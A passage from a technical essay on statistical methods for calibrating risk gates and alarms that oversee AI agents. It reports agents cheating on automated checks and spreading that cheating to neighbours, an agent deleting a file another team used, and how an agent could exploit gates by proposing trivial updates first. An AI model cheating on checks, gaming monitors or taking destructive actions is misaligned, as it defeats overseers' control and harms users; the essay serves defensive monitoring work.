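A level of 0.05 requires 19 cases. A level of 0.0005, the equal share for 100 actions, requires 1,999, or 20 weeks of data at 100 actions a week. The endless schedule 0.05/((k+1)(k+2)) requires 206,039 cases at k = 100, which would take about 40 years to collect at the same rate. If the series is shifted to start at its hundredth term, the hundredth action requires 7,959 cases. With too few cases, the method gives an infinite limit, and the gate has to use the safe default.

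When the log has between 1,999 and 3,998 cases, the limit is the highest score in it. Over that range, the error probability falls from 0.0005 to 0.00025. *Multi Split Conformal Prediction* (2021) proves that, with n cases, the error probability equals the stated level only when the level is a multiple of 1/(n + 1), and is otherwise lower. The operator can use the second-highest score once the log has 3,999 cases.

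A limit that depends on one extreme case is also unstable. If the losses follow the Pareto distribution with tail index 2, the correct reserve is 45. The largest of 1,999 such losses is below 29 in about a tenth of samples and above 138 in another tenth.

### Working with fewer cases

An operator could pool different kinds of action by dividing each loss by the amount at stake, so that coupons and refunds, for example, share one scale. This assumes that the scaled losses have the same distribution for every kind of action. If they don't, the limit is too loose for some kinds and too strict for others, even if it is right on average. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a possible example from tests of alarms on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in data that an agent reads. One monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.67% overall but 14.29% in the cases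 involving Slack. Both figures come from the same two false alarms, so the true gap could be much smaller.

Another approach is to fit a formula to the tail and extrapolate. A few hundred losses are enough to estimate the 95% quantile reasonably well. Suppose it is $300. If the tail is exponential, the 99.95% quantile is about $760. If it is Pareto with index 2, the quantile is $3,000. Data between the two quantiles would distinguish these cases, but the operator lacks them. Instead of extrapolating, Gao has the monitor abstain when there are too few cases.

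An operator can simulate as many cases as the budget allows, but they are useful for calibration only if simulated runs behave like live ones. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the two match in *AGENT-RISK*. They used a log of 7,200 episodes in which an agent worked in a sandboxed command line with nothing blocking its commands. From this log, they tried to predict the harm rate, meaning how often the agent would violate the sandbox's policy, under two new gates that refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. Because the log contained no refusals, it could not show what the agent would do after one. The log alone therefore gave only wide ranges for the harm rate, from 24.4% to 34.5% for the first gate and from 10.0% to 45.1% for the second. They had decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could be 95% confident that harm was at most 25% and task success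 at least 37%. Both ranges include 25%, so the log alone could not settle whether either gate met the harm limit.

They then restored saved copies of the sandbox from just before each gate's first refusal and reran the episodes from there. The reruns gave harm estimates of 27.9% for the first gate and 15.8% for the second, compared with 28.8% and 16.5% in live tests. Both methods led to rejecting the first gate and approving the second, but the reruns used half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions. A simpler calculation that treated each refusal as the end of the episode gave an estimate of 24.5% for the first gate and would have led to approving that gate.

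An error of less than one percentage point, though small for a 25% harm threshold, is large compared with the levels in an alpha-spending schedule. The gaps of 0.7 and 0.9 points are roughly three times the 0.25 points (0.0025) allotted to each of 20 weekly episodes. They may be partly noise, but live harm was higher than predicted in all four of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons of this kind. A simulator could generate 206,039 cases overnight, but the resulting limit would be accurate only if the simulator reproduced events that occur once in 200,000 actions.

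### Average coverage and coverage given the history

Split conformal prediction guarantees the level on average over all the calibration samples the operator might have collected, but the operator has only one. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes how much the error probability varies from sample to sample when the cases are independent. With 1,999 cases and a level of 0.0005, the true error probability exceeds 0.0005 in 37% of samples and 0.0015 in 5% of them. An operator whose sample is among that 5% faces at least a 14% chance of a shortfall over a week of 100 actions.

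For a fixed schedule, the average guarantee is still enough. The union bound adds up the probability of a shortfall at each step, and each of those probabilities is an average over calibration samples and histories. The bound holds even though all 100 actions use the same calibration cases. If the old and new cases are all exchangeable, the chance that any of 100 new scores exceeds the highest of 1,999 old ones is 100/2,099, or 4.8%, which is within the 5% budget.

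The guarantee holds on average, but not conditional on what has happened so far in the run. If the first action's loss exceeds its limit, that is evidence that the calibration sample was unlucky, and the chance that the second action exceeds the same limit rises to 2/2,001, twice the stated level. This does not invalidate a fixed schedule, which ignores the history, but it can invalidate a predictable schedule, which sets each level using what was known before the action.

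For example, suppose half of an agent's actions arise in customer disputes. At a level of 0.001, a limit calibrated on all actions together might fail in 0.2% of disputes and never in routine work, so its average failure rate is the intended 0.1%. One schedule assigns 0.001 to every second action, regardless of type, and sends the rest to their safe defaults. Over 100 actions it spends 0.05, and the expected number of shortfalls is also 0.05. Another schedule assigns 0.001 only to actions in disputes. It spends 0.05 too, but the expected number of shortfalls is 0.10. To keep that number within the amount spent, the error probability at each step must be at most α_s given the history.

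Calibrating disputes separately would fix this example, but it would require another 1,999 cases for a level of 0.0005. An operator can calibrate separately for groups of actions, but not for every possible history. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an impossibility result for continuous features, such as the exact amount of a refund. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee the right error rate at every value and still give useful limits.

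An operator can also guard against an unlucky sample by collecting more data. The highest of n independent scores is too low for a level α_s with probability (1 − α_s)ⁿ. To keep that probability at or below δ, the operator needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α_s)

Gao uses this formula for alarms. With δ at 0.05, it requires 59 cases instead of 19 when α_s is 0.05, and 5,990 instead of 1,999 when α_s is 0.0005. The risk δ also counts against the error budget. If the operator sets aside 0.01 of the 0.05 for an unlucky sample and divides the remaining 0.04 among 100 actions, each action's level is 0.0004 and the formula requires 11,511 cases. The formula assumes independent cases, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. If a schedule can choose among several levels, the limits for all of them must be reliable at once.

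### When the agent reacts to the gate

Chen warns that split conformal prediction generally loses its guarantee when the agent's behaviour depends on the limits. Suppose a gate underestimates the losses on refunds for lost parcels. The agent finds that the gate refuses other refunds but lets these through, so it proposes more of them. If all the shortfalls come from these refunds, and their share rises from 2% of the calibration cases to 20% of proposals, shortfalls become ten times as frequent.

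Telling the agent about a gate can change its behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues announced the gate in the agent's prompt, 181 of 400 episodes ended in an abort, more than they had predicted from logs of agents that had not been told. When the gate was unannounced, their predictions were compatible with the live results.

Agents can also react to each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or cheating to pass an automated check, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat offered little protection, since 34% of agents cheated after seeing that an AI reviewer had rejected one. If agents can read a shared record of what the gate refused, even the refusals can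 make later actions unlike the calibration cases.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method that needs no exchangeability. It adjusts the working level after every case:

new level = old level + η(target − error)

The error is 1 if the last loss exceeded its limit and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With a target of 0.1 and η = 0.005, each error lowers the level by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. Gibbs and Candès tested this adaptive method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. It performed well on all 12, while a fixed level failed for some, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

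They also proved that, for any sequence of data, the share of errors over T cases differs from the target by at most (max{a₁, 1 − a₁} + η)/(Tη), where a₁ is the starting level, so the difference shrinks to zero as T grows. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it covers only the average over all the cases.

A target for the average shortfall rate is much weaker than a bound on the whole run. A 5% target permits five shortfalls in every 100 actions, whereas an error budget of 0.05 permits a 5% chance of any shortfall during the run. The average also doesn't restrict which actions fall short, so a gate could meet the 5% target by refusing 95 of every 100 actions and reserving nothing for the other five.

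Lowering the target to 0.0005 doesn't solve the problem. With η = 0.005, one shortfall pushes the working level below zero, where the limit is infinite. Each refused action then counts as a success and raises the level by only 0.0000025, so the gate refuses about 1,800 actions before it executes another. Even over a year's 5,200 actions, the proof guarantees only a worst-case shortfall rate of 3.9%, or about 200 shortfalls. The method also requires each loss to be known soon after the action. It corrects the limit only after something has gone wrong, which can be acceptable for small refunds but doesn't protect against the first deleted database.

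### From probe scores to alarms

Gao's study shows how calibration can fail even when a monitor seems accurate. It tests probes, small classifiers that compute a suspicion score from a language model's internal activations. Researchers often judge probes by AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one. An operator also has to find a threshold that rarely stops safe work.

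The study covers four settings: recognising high-stakes inputs, predicting refusals, predicting whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction (AgentDojo), and predicting failures in a browser agent. In each, Gao used calibration cases to fix the thresholds before running the test.

| Setting | Safe calibration cases | Unsafe cases detected, 5% limit | Unsafe cases detected, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
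| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 64% | 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 72% | 78% |
| Injected instructions | 100 | 3% | 58% |
| Browser agent | 23 | abstained | abstained |

These figures are for monitors that combine activations with information visible from outside the model. In the first two settings, they kept false alarms within the limits. On AgentDojo, the thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% for activations alone and 20.0% for the combined monitor. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of at least 18.7% would have been about 0.2%, so the test tasks probably differed too much from the calibration tasks. A different activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 on AgentDojo but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit. For the browser agent, the monitor correctly abstained because it had only 23 calibration cases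 and needed 29 for a 10% limit. The AgentDojo and browser results come from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the detection rates may not hold for larger models.

Each AgentDojo case contained ten attempts at the same task, and Gao calibrated on the highest score among the safe attempts. Calibrating on single attempts would have been a mistake, because a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt becomes about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent attempts.

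An operator can apply the same idea to a whole run of an agent by ranking the highest scores from past runs, instead of finding a separate limit for each action's level. For α = 0.05, this requires 19 runs. At 100 actions per run, that is 1,900 actions, close to the 1,999 cases needed for separate limits. The actions within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs themselves are exchangeable. But the operator can no longer assign stricter levels to deletions than to coupons, and the past runs must have operated under the same gate.

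### Checks before and after a model change

Calibration for one model may not carry over to another. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, although the two Gemini 4 reports are dated only six days apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One test agent, assigned to free space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

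Cheating rates don't measure losses, but if shortfalls rose in proportion to cheating, replacing Neon with Hydrogen would multiply them by 2.3, and a weekly error budget of 0.05 would become a risk of about 11%. The new model's general ability can't be used to predict the change, because tests by the UK's AI Security Institute found no relation between a model's capability and its propensity to cheat, CyberScoop reports.

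Counting shortfalls by type of action can reveal a bad limit, though slowly. At a level of 0.0005, 400 deletions should produce 0.2 shortfalls on average. The probability of two or more is about 2%, so a second shortfall is a good reason to recalibrate. An absence of shortfalls is weaker evidence, because after 2,000 actions without one, the true rate could still be 0.0015, three times the level. A second limit at 5%, used only as a check, reveals a change in the losses within a week, though it cannot verify the far tail. About five of every 100 losses should exceed this limit, and the probability of 12 or more is about 0.4% if the losses are independent.

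The operator should also test the limits on runs that weren't used to set them. These should be whole runs, because actions from the same run often share a cause. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in one published test set also appeared in the training data, and so reported separate results for the other 762. If 59 independent held-out runs contain no shortfall, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of runs have one.

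The log has to record the size and timing of each loss. Zhao and colleagues considered gates that end an episode at the first risky command. With the harm at each step on record, they could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4%. Without that record, the bound rose to 15.9%, because they couldn't tell whether the harm came before or after the stop. The log should also identify the version of the model and its tools, since a provider can change either without changing the name.

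Old logs may be of little use after a model change. Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs and random seeds from 99 logged episodes, and it reproduced none of them, whereas the original model reproduced them all. The operator therefore needs new cases. At 100 actions a week in total, collecting 1,999 for each of five action types would take almost two years, and few models stay in service that long. For most operators, a level of 0.0005 is practical only for actions they can pool or simulate convincingly. They can reserve capped payments in full without calibration, and keep the remaining actions on their safe defaults until the new model has its own record.

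## Changing the schedule while the agent runs

A schedule fixed in advance doesn't account for what the operator learns during the run. By Wednesday, the operator may know that the agent will take 60 actions that week instead of 100, or that a database migration has moved to Friday, and may want to give the remaining actions different levels.

### Three conditions and a short proof

An operator may change the levels during a run and keep the same guarantee if three conditions hold:

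1. Each level α_s is predictable, so the operator sets it before step s takes effect.
2. The levels add up to at most α, whatever happens during the run.
3. Given everything known before step s, the probability of an error at that step is at most α_s.

The probability of any error during the run is then at most α. To prove it, write E_s for an error at step s and H_s for the history before that step:

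P(any error) ≤ Σ P(E_s) = Σ E[P(E_s | H_s)] ≤ Σ E[α_s] = E[Σ α_s] ≤ α

The first inequality is the union bound. The next step, an equality, averages each step's error probability over all possible histories. The second inequality follows from condition 3, and the last from condition 2. Condition 3 is meaningful only if α_s is a definite number once the history is known, which predictability guarantees.

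Suppose the gate has executed 40 actions at a level of 0.0005 each, spending 0.02 and leaving 0.03. If the operator now expects 20 more actions instead of 60, each can have a level of 0.0015, which cuts the Pareto reserve from 45 to 26. The history also includes the proposal, so the gate may assign a smaller level to a deletion than to a coupon. Condition 3 must then hold separately for deletions and coupons.

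Choosing a level after seeing the result breaks the guarantee, even if the levels still add up to α. Suppose an alarm gives each action a p-value, the probability that an acceptable action would look at least as suspicious. The operator has a false-alarm budget of 0.05 for two actions, waits for both p-values, and assigns the whole 0.05 to the smaller one. A false alarm now occurs if either p-value is 0.05 or less. For two independent, acceptable actions, the probability of that is 9.75%. With 100 actions it is 99.4%, the same as if every action were tested at 0.05 without a shared budget. The gate should log each level before it executes the action, so an auditor can check the order.

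### Why a harmless outcome returns almost nothing

An action's level is spent even if the action does no harm. Suppose the first action has a level of 0.025 and is harmless. If the gate reused that 0.025 for the next action, and did the same after every harmless outcome, and each action had a 2.5% chance of an error, the probability of at least one error over 100 independent actions would be 92%.

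The first action's level covered the risk of allowing that action, and the gate has already allowed it. Out of 1,000 such runs, 25 go wrong at the first action, and the operator is looking at one of the other 975. If the second action also has a level of 0.025, about 24 of those 975 go wrong. Together, the two actions use the whole 0.05.

A harmless outcome does return a very small amount. Only 975 of the 1,000 runs remain, so the second level can be 0.025/0.975, or about 0.0256, without pushing the total above 0.05. A gate recovers its full level only if it never took the risk, for example because it used the safe default.

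### Passing a level on after an approval

Tests of updates can sometimes recover more. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) adapts online fallback, a procedure Tian and Ramdas published in 2021, to the approval of successive control policies. Here α limits false clearances, and each test has its own share of it. If a test approves the update, its whole level passes to the next test, in addition to that next test's own share. If the test refuses the update, its level is lost.

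With shares of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 for three tests, the levels are:

| Results of tests 1 and 2 | Level of test 1 | Level of test 2 | Level of test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, approved | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Approved, refused | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Refused, approved | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Refused, refused | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

After two approvals the levels add up to 0.11, so condition 2 fails and the guarantee needs another argument. If an approval was correct, the update was safe, so the test could not have produced a false clearance and its level adds nothing to the risk. If the approval was wrong, the run already contains a false clearance, and further ones cannot raise the probability of having at least one. But if a refused update was unsafe, the test did risk clearing it, so its level counts. Suppose the first update is safe and the other two are unsafe. In the worst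 case the first test approves, and the levels at risk are then 0.04 and 0.01, or 0.05 in total. If all three updates are unsafe, the levels at risk until the first error are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, which also total 0.05.

This procedure does not work for reserve shortfalls. Unlike a false clearance, which depends on a fixed fact about the update, a shortfall depends on how the loss turns out. Even if an action's loss stayed within its reserve, the loss could have been larger and exceeded it.

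Another drawback of online fallback is that wrongly approving an update makes the next test more permissive than a refusal would have. The guarantee limits only the chance of a first mistake. This is tolerable if the operator watches approved updates closely and can withdraw them, but harder to accept in a gate that approves payments one after another.

### Earning new budget

Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, can keep testing indefinitely because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong rejections among all rejections. Each rejection raises the number of errors this limit allows, so the method adds to the error budget after each one.

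*Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (Yao, Sun and Gang, 2025) extends this to overlapping experiments that researchers check continually. Each experiment compares two versions of something, such as a web page. At every check, the researchers can select a version, collect more data or drop the experiment. The method limits the false selection rate, the expected share of selections that are wrong.

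The first k experiments each start with a level of α/k. Every selection after the first adds α/k to the level of each of the next k experiments. The method keeps the sum of the levels, divided by the number of selections (or by 1 if there are none yet), at or below α. The first selection adds nothing because the divisor is 1 both before and after it. With α = 0.05 and k = 10, the first ten experiments start at 0.005. If every experiment ends in a selection, the level is 0.05 from the twelfth experiment on.

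The levels must be predictable here too, meaning that the level for an experiment may depend only on experiments that started before it. Yao and colleagues give counterexamples in which the false selection rate rises when the levels don't meet the required conditions.

For an agent's updates, a false selection rate of 5% would allow about five bad updates among 100 approved ones. The agent could also improve a risky update's chances of approval by first proposing a series of trivial ones. In the example with k = 10, eleven easy approvals raise the level for the next update from 0.005 to 0.05. Online fallback also raises later levels after easy approvals, but it keeps the probability of any false clearance at or below α. Alpha-investing therefore suits decisions that are easy to reverse, such as the wording of customer replies. Yao and colleagues also rely on collecting data until the evidence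 is clear, which a gate cannot do for a single deletion.

### Dejavu: approving a policy from its predecessor's data

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, tests a new policy (the program that chooses a machine's actions) before it acts in the real environment. The new policy has trained in a simulator, while an old policy is operating safely in the real environment. Dejavu uses only recorded runs of the old policy to test whether the new policy's expected cost is below a fixed limit.

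It does this by reweighting the records. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.3 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.6, the action counts double. Multiplying these ratios along a run gives the weight of each later cost, and the weighted average estimates the new policy's cost. Dejavu then computes an upper confidence bound that remains valid however often the operator checks it, and promotes the new policy if the bound is below the cost limit. A poor simulator tends to produce candidates that need more data or fail the test, but doesn't make the test less reliable.

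Dejavu's budget follows the infinite series α/((k+1)(k+2)), with one term for each stream. A stream is the set of candidates tested against the same old policy. When a candidate fails, the next one is tested on the same records plus any new ones. This saves data but makes predictability harder to maintain, because a level chosen after the first failure would depend on records that the second test also uses. Before collecting any data, Dejavu therefore fixes the level for every test the stream could contain.

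Part of a stream's budget goes to its first test, and Dejavu holds back the rest for later tests. (Tangri and Calliess call the held-back fraction a reserve, although it is a share of probability and not an amount of money.) The fraction is

φ = (refusals so far + 1)/(tests so far + 2)

which approximates the refusal rate. The experiments used α = 0.075, so the first stream receives 0.0375 and holds back half. Its first test has a level of 0.0188, its second 0.0094 and its third 0.0031. If the first candidate passes, its 0.0188 carries over and the next stream opens with a test at 0.0271. The held-back half is lost, even though those tests never took place, because the records determined whether they would.

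During a long series of promotions, the level rises towards 0.048, whereas under the plain series the hundredth test would have a level of 0.0000074. Tangri and Calliess prove a lower bound on the expected amount of data that grows with the logarithm of 1/level. By that measure, the hundredth test would need about 3.9 times as much data at a level of 0.0000074 as at 0.048.

They compared Dejavu with three other methods on simulated tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that must reach a goal without entering hazards, and a walk across a frozen lake. They deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic. The total error budget was 0.10, of which 0.025 covered the possibility that the initial policy was unsafe. In 20 runs per task, Dejavu stayed within its limit on all three tasks and earned more reward than HCPI and SPiDR, the other two methods that stayed safe. HCPI,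 an earlier testing method, hardly improved on its starting policy. SPiDR, which trains cautiously in simulation and deploys without a test, needed tuning for each task. CPO, which trained directly in the real environment, earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that broke the cost limit.

Twenty runs are too few to confirm a 10% limit. Even if none of the 20 had been unsafe, the true rate could be as high as 14%. The theorem also does not strictly cover these experiments, so the evidence for their safety is the observed results. Products of ratios can become enormous, so Dejavu caps each weight at about 2.7, and the proof assumes that the cap never takes effect. In the experiments it did, and the capped weights kept on average 80%, 92% and 98% of the total in the three tasks. The missing weight makes a candidate's estimated cost too low. If a fifth of the weight were missing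 at every step of the running task, the test could miss a cost of up to 20, when the limit was 5. The real bias was probably much smaller, since that figure assumes the maximum cost wherever weight is missing.

The method would be difficult to apply to a language-model agent. It can evaluate a new agent only on actions that the old one sometimes takes, so if the old agent never refunds more than $500, its logs can't be used to evaluate larger refunds. The ratios multiply over every step, so their product could reach the cap in a long conversation even if the model changes only modestly. Dejavu also forbids training the candidate on the current policy's real-world data, but agents are often trained on their own logs.

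### Self-generated updates and schedules tuned on logs

Lonkar's scheme lets an agent learn from its own logs because the operator freezes each update before drawing fresh examples to test it. If anyone uses the results to revise the update, the revised version needs another fresh sample. Dejavu can reuse its records after a refusal because those records did not influence the next candidate.

Lonkar's levels depend only on a test's position in the sequence, so the hundredth update is tested at the same tiny level whether the first 99 passed or failed. Online fallback could probably help, since each test has its own data and a limited chance of a false adoption. But Lonkar's union bound keeps the confidence bounds for all candidates valid at once, including the rejected ones, and passing levels on would lose that guarantee.

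The scheme also guards against small losses that add up over many updates. If each update could lose 0.02 on some capability relative to the version before it, ten updates could lose 0.2 without failing a test. Lonkar therefore compares each update's protected capabilities with those of a fixed reference version, and requires a separate test before the operator replaces the reference. The only experiment is a statistical simulation, so nobody yet knows how many useful updates the scheme would reject in a working agent.

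*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* adjusts the schedule between runs instead of during them. It studies systems that generate proposals until an automatic check accepts one or more, when only a more resource-intensive check can establish whether they are correct. The method replays labelled past runs to find the common factor for its shares of α. The paper develops a calibration method that doesn't assume a larger factor means a larger share of errors, because a larger factor may also let in more correct proposals or end the run sooner.

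In a synthetic test, the quick check became steadily less informative over 50 rounds. The tuned schedule produced 8.2% wrong acceptances against a limit of 10%, while the untuned one stayed far below the limit. The tuning used 500 labelled runs, plus another 100 to build the evidence scores. It could choose factors up to 16. At that factor the shares would add up to 16α, so the guarantee would come from the logs rather than the union bound.

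If a run stops at its first acceptance, the expected proportion of wrong acceptances is the probability of accepting something wrong, so the guarantee is as strong as an ordinary error budget's, but only for that run. Over 100 runs with a 10% limit on each, an operator could expect up to ten wrong acceptances. As with calibration, the operator has to tune again after changing the model.

### Dividing risk by optimisation

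Control engineers divide a failure probability over time in much the same way, but they calculate the shares that make the plan cheapest. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, describe a planner for aircraft and spacecraft that must keep the probability of breaking any constraint below a stated limit. It uses the union bound to give each constraint a share δ. If position errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the share determines a safety margin:

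m(δ) = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Ono and colleagues illustrate the choice with a racing car whose probability of hitting a wall must be at most 0.1%. Driving close to the wall saves more time at a corner than on a straight, so a good driver takes more of the permitted risk at the corner.

Suppose the car passes one straight and one corner, and σ is 1 metre at both. Each metre of margin adds 0.1 seconds on the straight and 1 second at the corner.

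| Share on the straight | Share at the corner | Margin on the straight | Margin at the corner | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 3.29 m | 3.29 m | 3.62 s |
| 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 3.72 m | 3.12 m | 3.49 s |

Both plans satisfy the 0.1% limit, and the unequal one loses 3.5% less time. The gain is modest because large errors are so rare under a normal distribution that the margin hardly depends on the share. With Pareto errors of tail index 2, the same change would reduce the lost time by 12%.

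Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, point out that fixed shares stay the same whether an obstacle is near or far away. Their controller recalculates the shares as the vehicle moves. At each step it plans a limited number of steps ahead and carries out only the first. Each new plan gets the full permitted probability, so the limit applies to each planning window and not to the whole journey.

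An operator who wants a limit for the whole run must optimise only what remains. Once the car has passed the straight, the 0.0001 assigned to it is used up, and the driver can redistribute the other 0.0009 over the road ahead. This satisfies the three conditions, provided each new share depends only on what has already happened.

To optimise the shares, the operator needs to forecast the remaining steps and how much caution would hinder the task at each one. The operator can do this for a scripted database migration. With a customer service agent, the operator doesn't know what the next customer will want, so simple rules such as levels proportional to exposure are more realistic.

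### When the budget runs out

A gate can stop approving actions before it has spent its budget. Suppose it limits shortfalls with the schedule 0.05/((k+1)(k+2)) and has 1,999 calibration cases, enough for levels down to 0.0005. The tenth action's level is 0.00045, which is too small, so the gate uses the safe default. The default uses none of the budget, so the gate tests the next proposal at the same level and refuses it too. The tenth of the budget left after nine executed actions is never used.

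If refusals rise sharply, the operator can look for the cause by recomputing the refused decisions at the level used for the first action, without executing anything. If most of the proposals would have passed at that level, the schedule caused the increase. If most would still have failed, the agent has probably started proposing riskier actions.

An alarm that is allowed only a limited number of false alarms fails in the opposite direction. As its level approaches zero, the evidence needed to trigger it grows without limit, until it stays silent whatever the agent does. On a dashboard, this silence looks like good behaviour. The dashboard should therefore show the alarm's current level next to its status, and the operator should set a minimum level below which the alarm counts as switched off.

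One response to an exhausted budget is to stop. A gate then uses the safe default for every further action. With an alarm, the operator has to stop the agent, which would otherwise continue unmonitored.

New data can help if probability remains but the levels are too small to use, though it can't restore probability the gate has already spent. In the example, the gate could execute the tenth action with 200 more calibration cases, and the eleventh with another 440. Tests of averages need much less data.

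The operator can also declare a new budget. A second budget of 0.05 raises the limit for the whole period to 0.10, and the operator should state that total instead of describing the next action as the start of a new run. The operator has to fix the maximum number of budgets before the run starts, because unlimited renewals would remove the overall limit, just as restarting the schedule does. Switching to alpha-investing at that point would replace the original promise, because the operator would then accept a certain share of errors, while the first budget was meant to prevent any.

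## Monitoring with one running evidence score

An alpha-spending schedule gives every action its own test and a small share of α. But some questions about an agent stay the same for the whole run, such as whether more than 1% of its refunds are wrong. For such a question, each action adds evidence about the same hypothesis, so the operator can combine the evidence in one running score and stop the agent when the score crosses a fixed threshold.

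### A fair bet

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains such scores through gambling. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each action, bets that the agent will do something harmful. The odds are fair if the agent is acceptable, meaning each dollar bet returns one dollar on average. The gambler can change the bet after every action but cannot borrow. No strategy makes money on average against an acceptable agent. If the $1 has grown to $20, either the gambler has been lucky or the agent is not acceptable.

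The gambler's wealth after action t, written M_t, is the evidence score. If the hypothesis is true, the score does not grow on average, whatever has happened so far:

E[M_t | H_t] ≤ M_{t−1}

Here H_t is the history before action t. A score with this property is a supermartingale, or a martingale if the two sides are equal. If it also starts at 1 and never becomes negative, it is a test supermartingale. An e-process is a nonnegative score whose expected value, if the hypothesis is true, is at most 1 no matter when the operator stops. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but some e-processes are not test supermartingales. For example, if a gambler plays several games at once, each against a different version of the hypothesis, the lowest of the gambler's balances is an e-process but may not be a test supermartingale.

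Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often such a score ever becomes large by chance:

P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

To see why, take α = 0.05 and suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20. No quitting rule makes a fair game profitable on average, so the gambler's final wealth averages at most $1. If the gambler reached $20 more than 5% of the time, those wins alone would add more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 to the average, which is impossible.

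The inequality covers the highest value the score ever reaches, so an operator can check the score after every action, for as long as the agent runs, without using any extra α. The only restriction is that each bet must be predictable, meaning it is chosen before its outcome is seen, since a gambler who bets afterward can always win. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow repeated checking, though people often do it anyway. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

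### 1% against 5%

Suppose an operator accepts harmful side effects in at most 1% of an agent's actions and worries that the true rate is 5%. Each action either causes a harmful side effect (an event) or is clean. The monitor multiplies the score by the probability of that outcome at 5%, divided by its probability at 1%:

event: 0.05/0.01 = 5

clean action: 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96

At a true rate of 1%, the average factor is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1, so the bet is fair. At 0.5% the average is 0.98, so the gambler expects to lose money. The score is therefore valid for every rate up to 1%. The events need not be independent, as long as the probability of an event, given the history, never exceeds 1%. Ramdas and colleagues note that for two exact hypotheses, this ratio makes the logarithm of the score grow fastest on average when the alternative is true.

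With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Two events together multiply the score by 25, so they bring it to the threshold only if at most five clean actions come before the second event.

| Events so far | Most clean actions before the latest event for the score to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 44 |
| 4 | 83 |
| 5 | 122 |

At a true rate of 5%, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.05 ln 5 + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041 per action. It has to reach ln 20, about 3.0, which suggests a crossing after roughly 73 actions. The actual average is somewhat longer because the score usually jumps past the line instead of landing on it. These jumps also keep the chance of a false alarm below the guaranteed limit of 1 in 20. At a true rate of 1%, it is about 3%, even if the run never ends.

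A single test at the end of a 100-action week would raise an alarm at four events, while the running score may need five because it is checked after every action. But the running score can stop the agent before the week ends, for example on Tuesday.

### Where the score is slow or wrong

The score is slow when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. Its logarithm grows on average only if the rate is above 2.5%, so an agent that causes harm at 2%, twice the limit, will usually drive the score down. Ramdas and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to divide the initial $1 among several alternatives. With 50 cents on 5% and 50 cents on 2%, the score should cross the threshold after about 940 actions at a true rate of 2%, judging by its average growth. If the true rate is 5%, splitting the dollar raises the estimated time only from 73 actions to 89.

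Missed events have a similar effect. If reviewers notice only half of the harmful side effects, a true rate of 5% looks like 2.5%, and the score doesn't rise.

A long good record also delays the alarm. At a true rate of 1%, the score has typically fallen to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ after ten weeks. If an update then raises the rate to 5%, the score takes about 670 actions to reach 20. To shorten this delay, the operator can start a fresh score every week and give each one a share of α from an endless schedule. With the schedule 0.05/((k+1)(k+2)), the eleventh score has a level of 0.00038 and a line at 2,640, which it should reach after about 190 actions.

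The most serious problem is a wrong reference rate. Suppose acceptable agents cause events at a rate of 1.2%, but the monitor uses 1%. The average factor is then 1.008 instead of 1. The limit on false alarms rises from 5% to 11% over 100 actions, and after about 370 actions it exceeds 100%, so there is no longer any guarantee.

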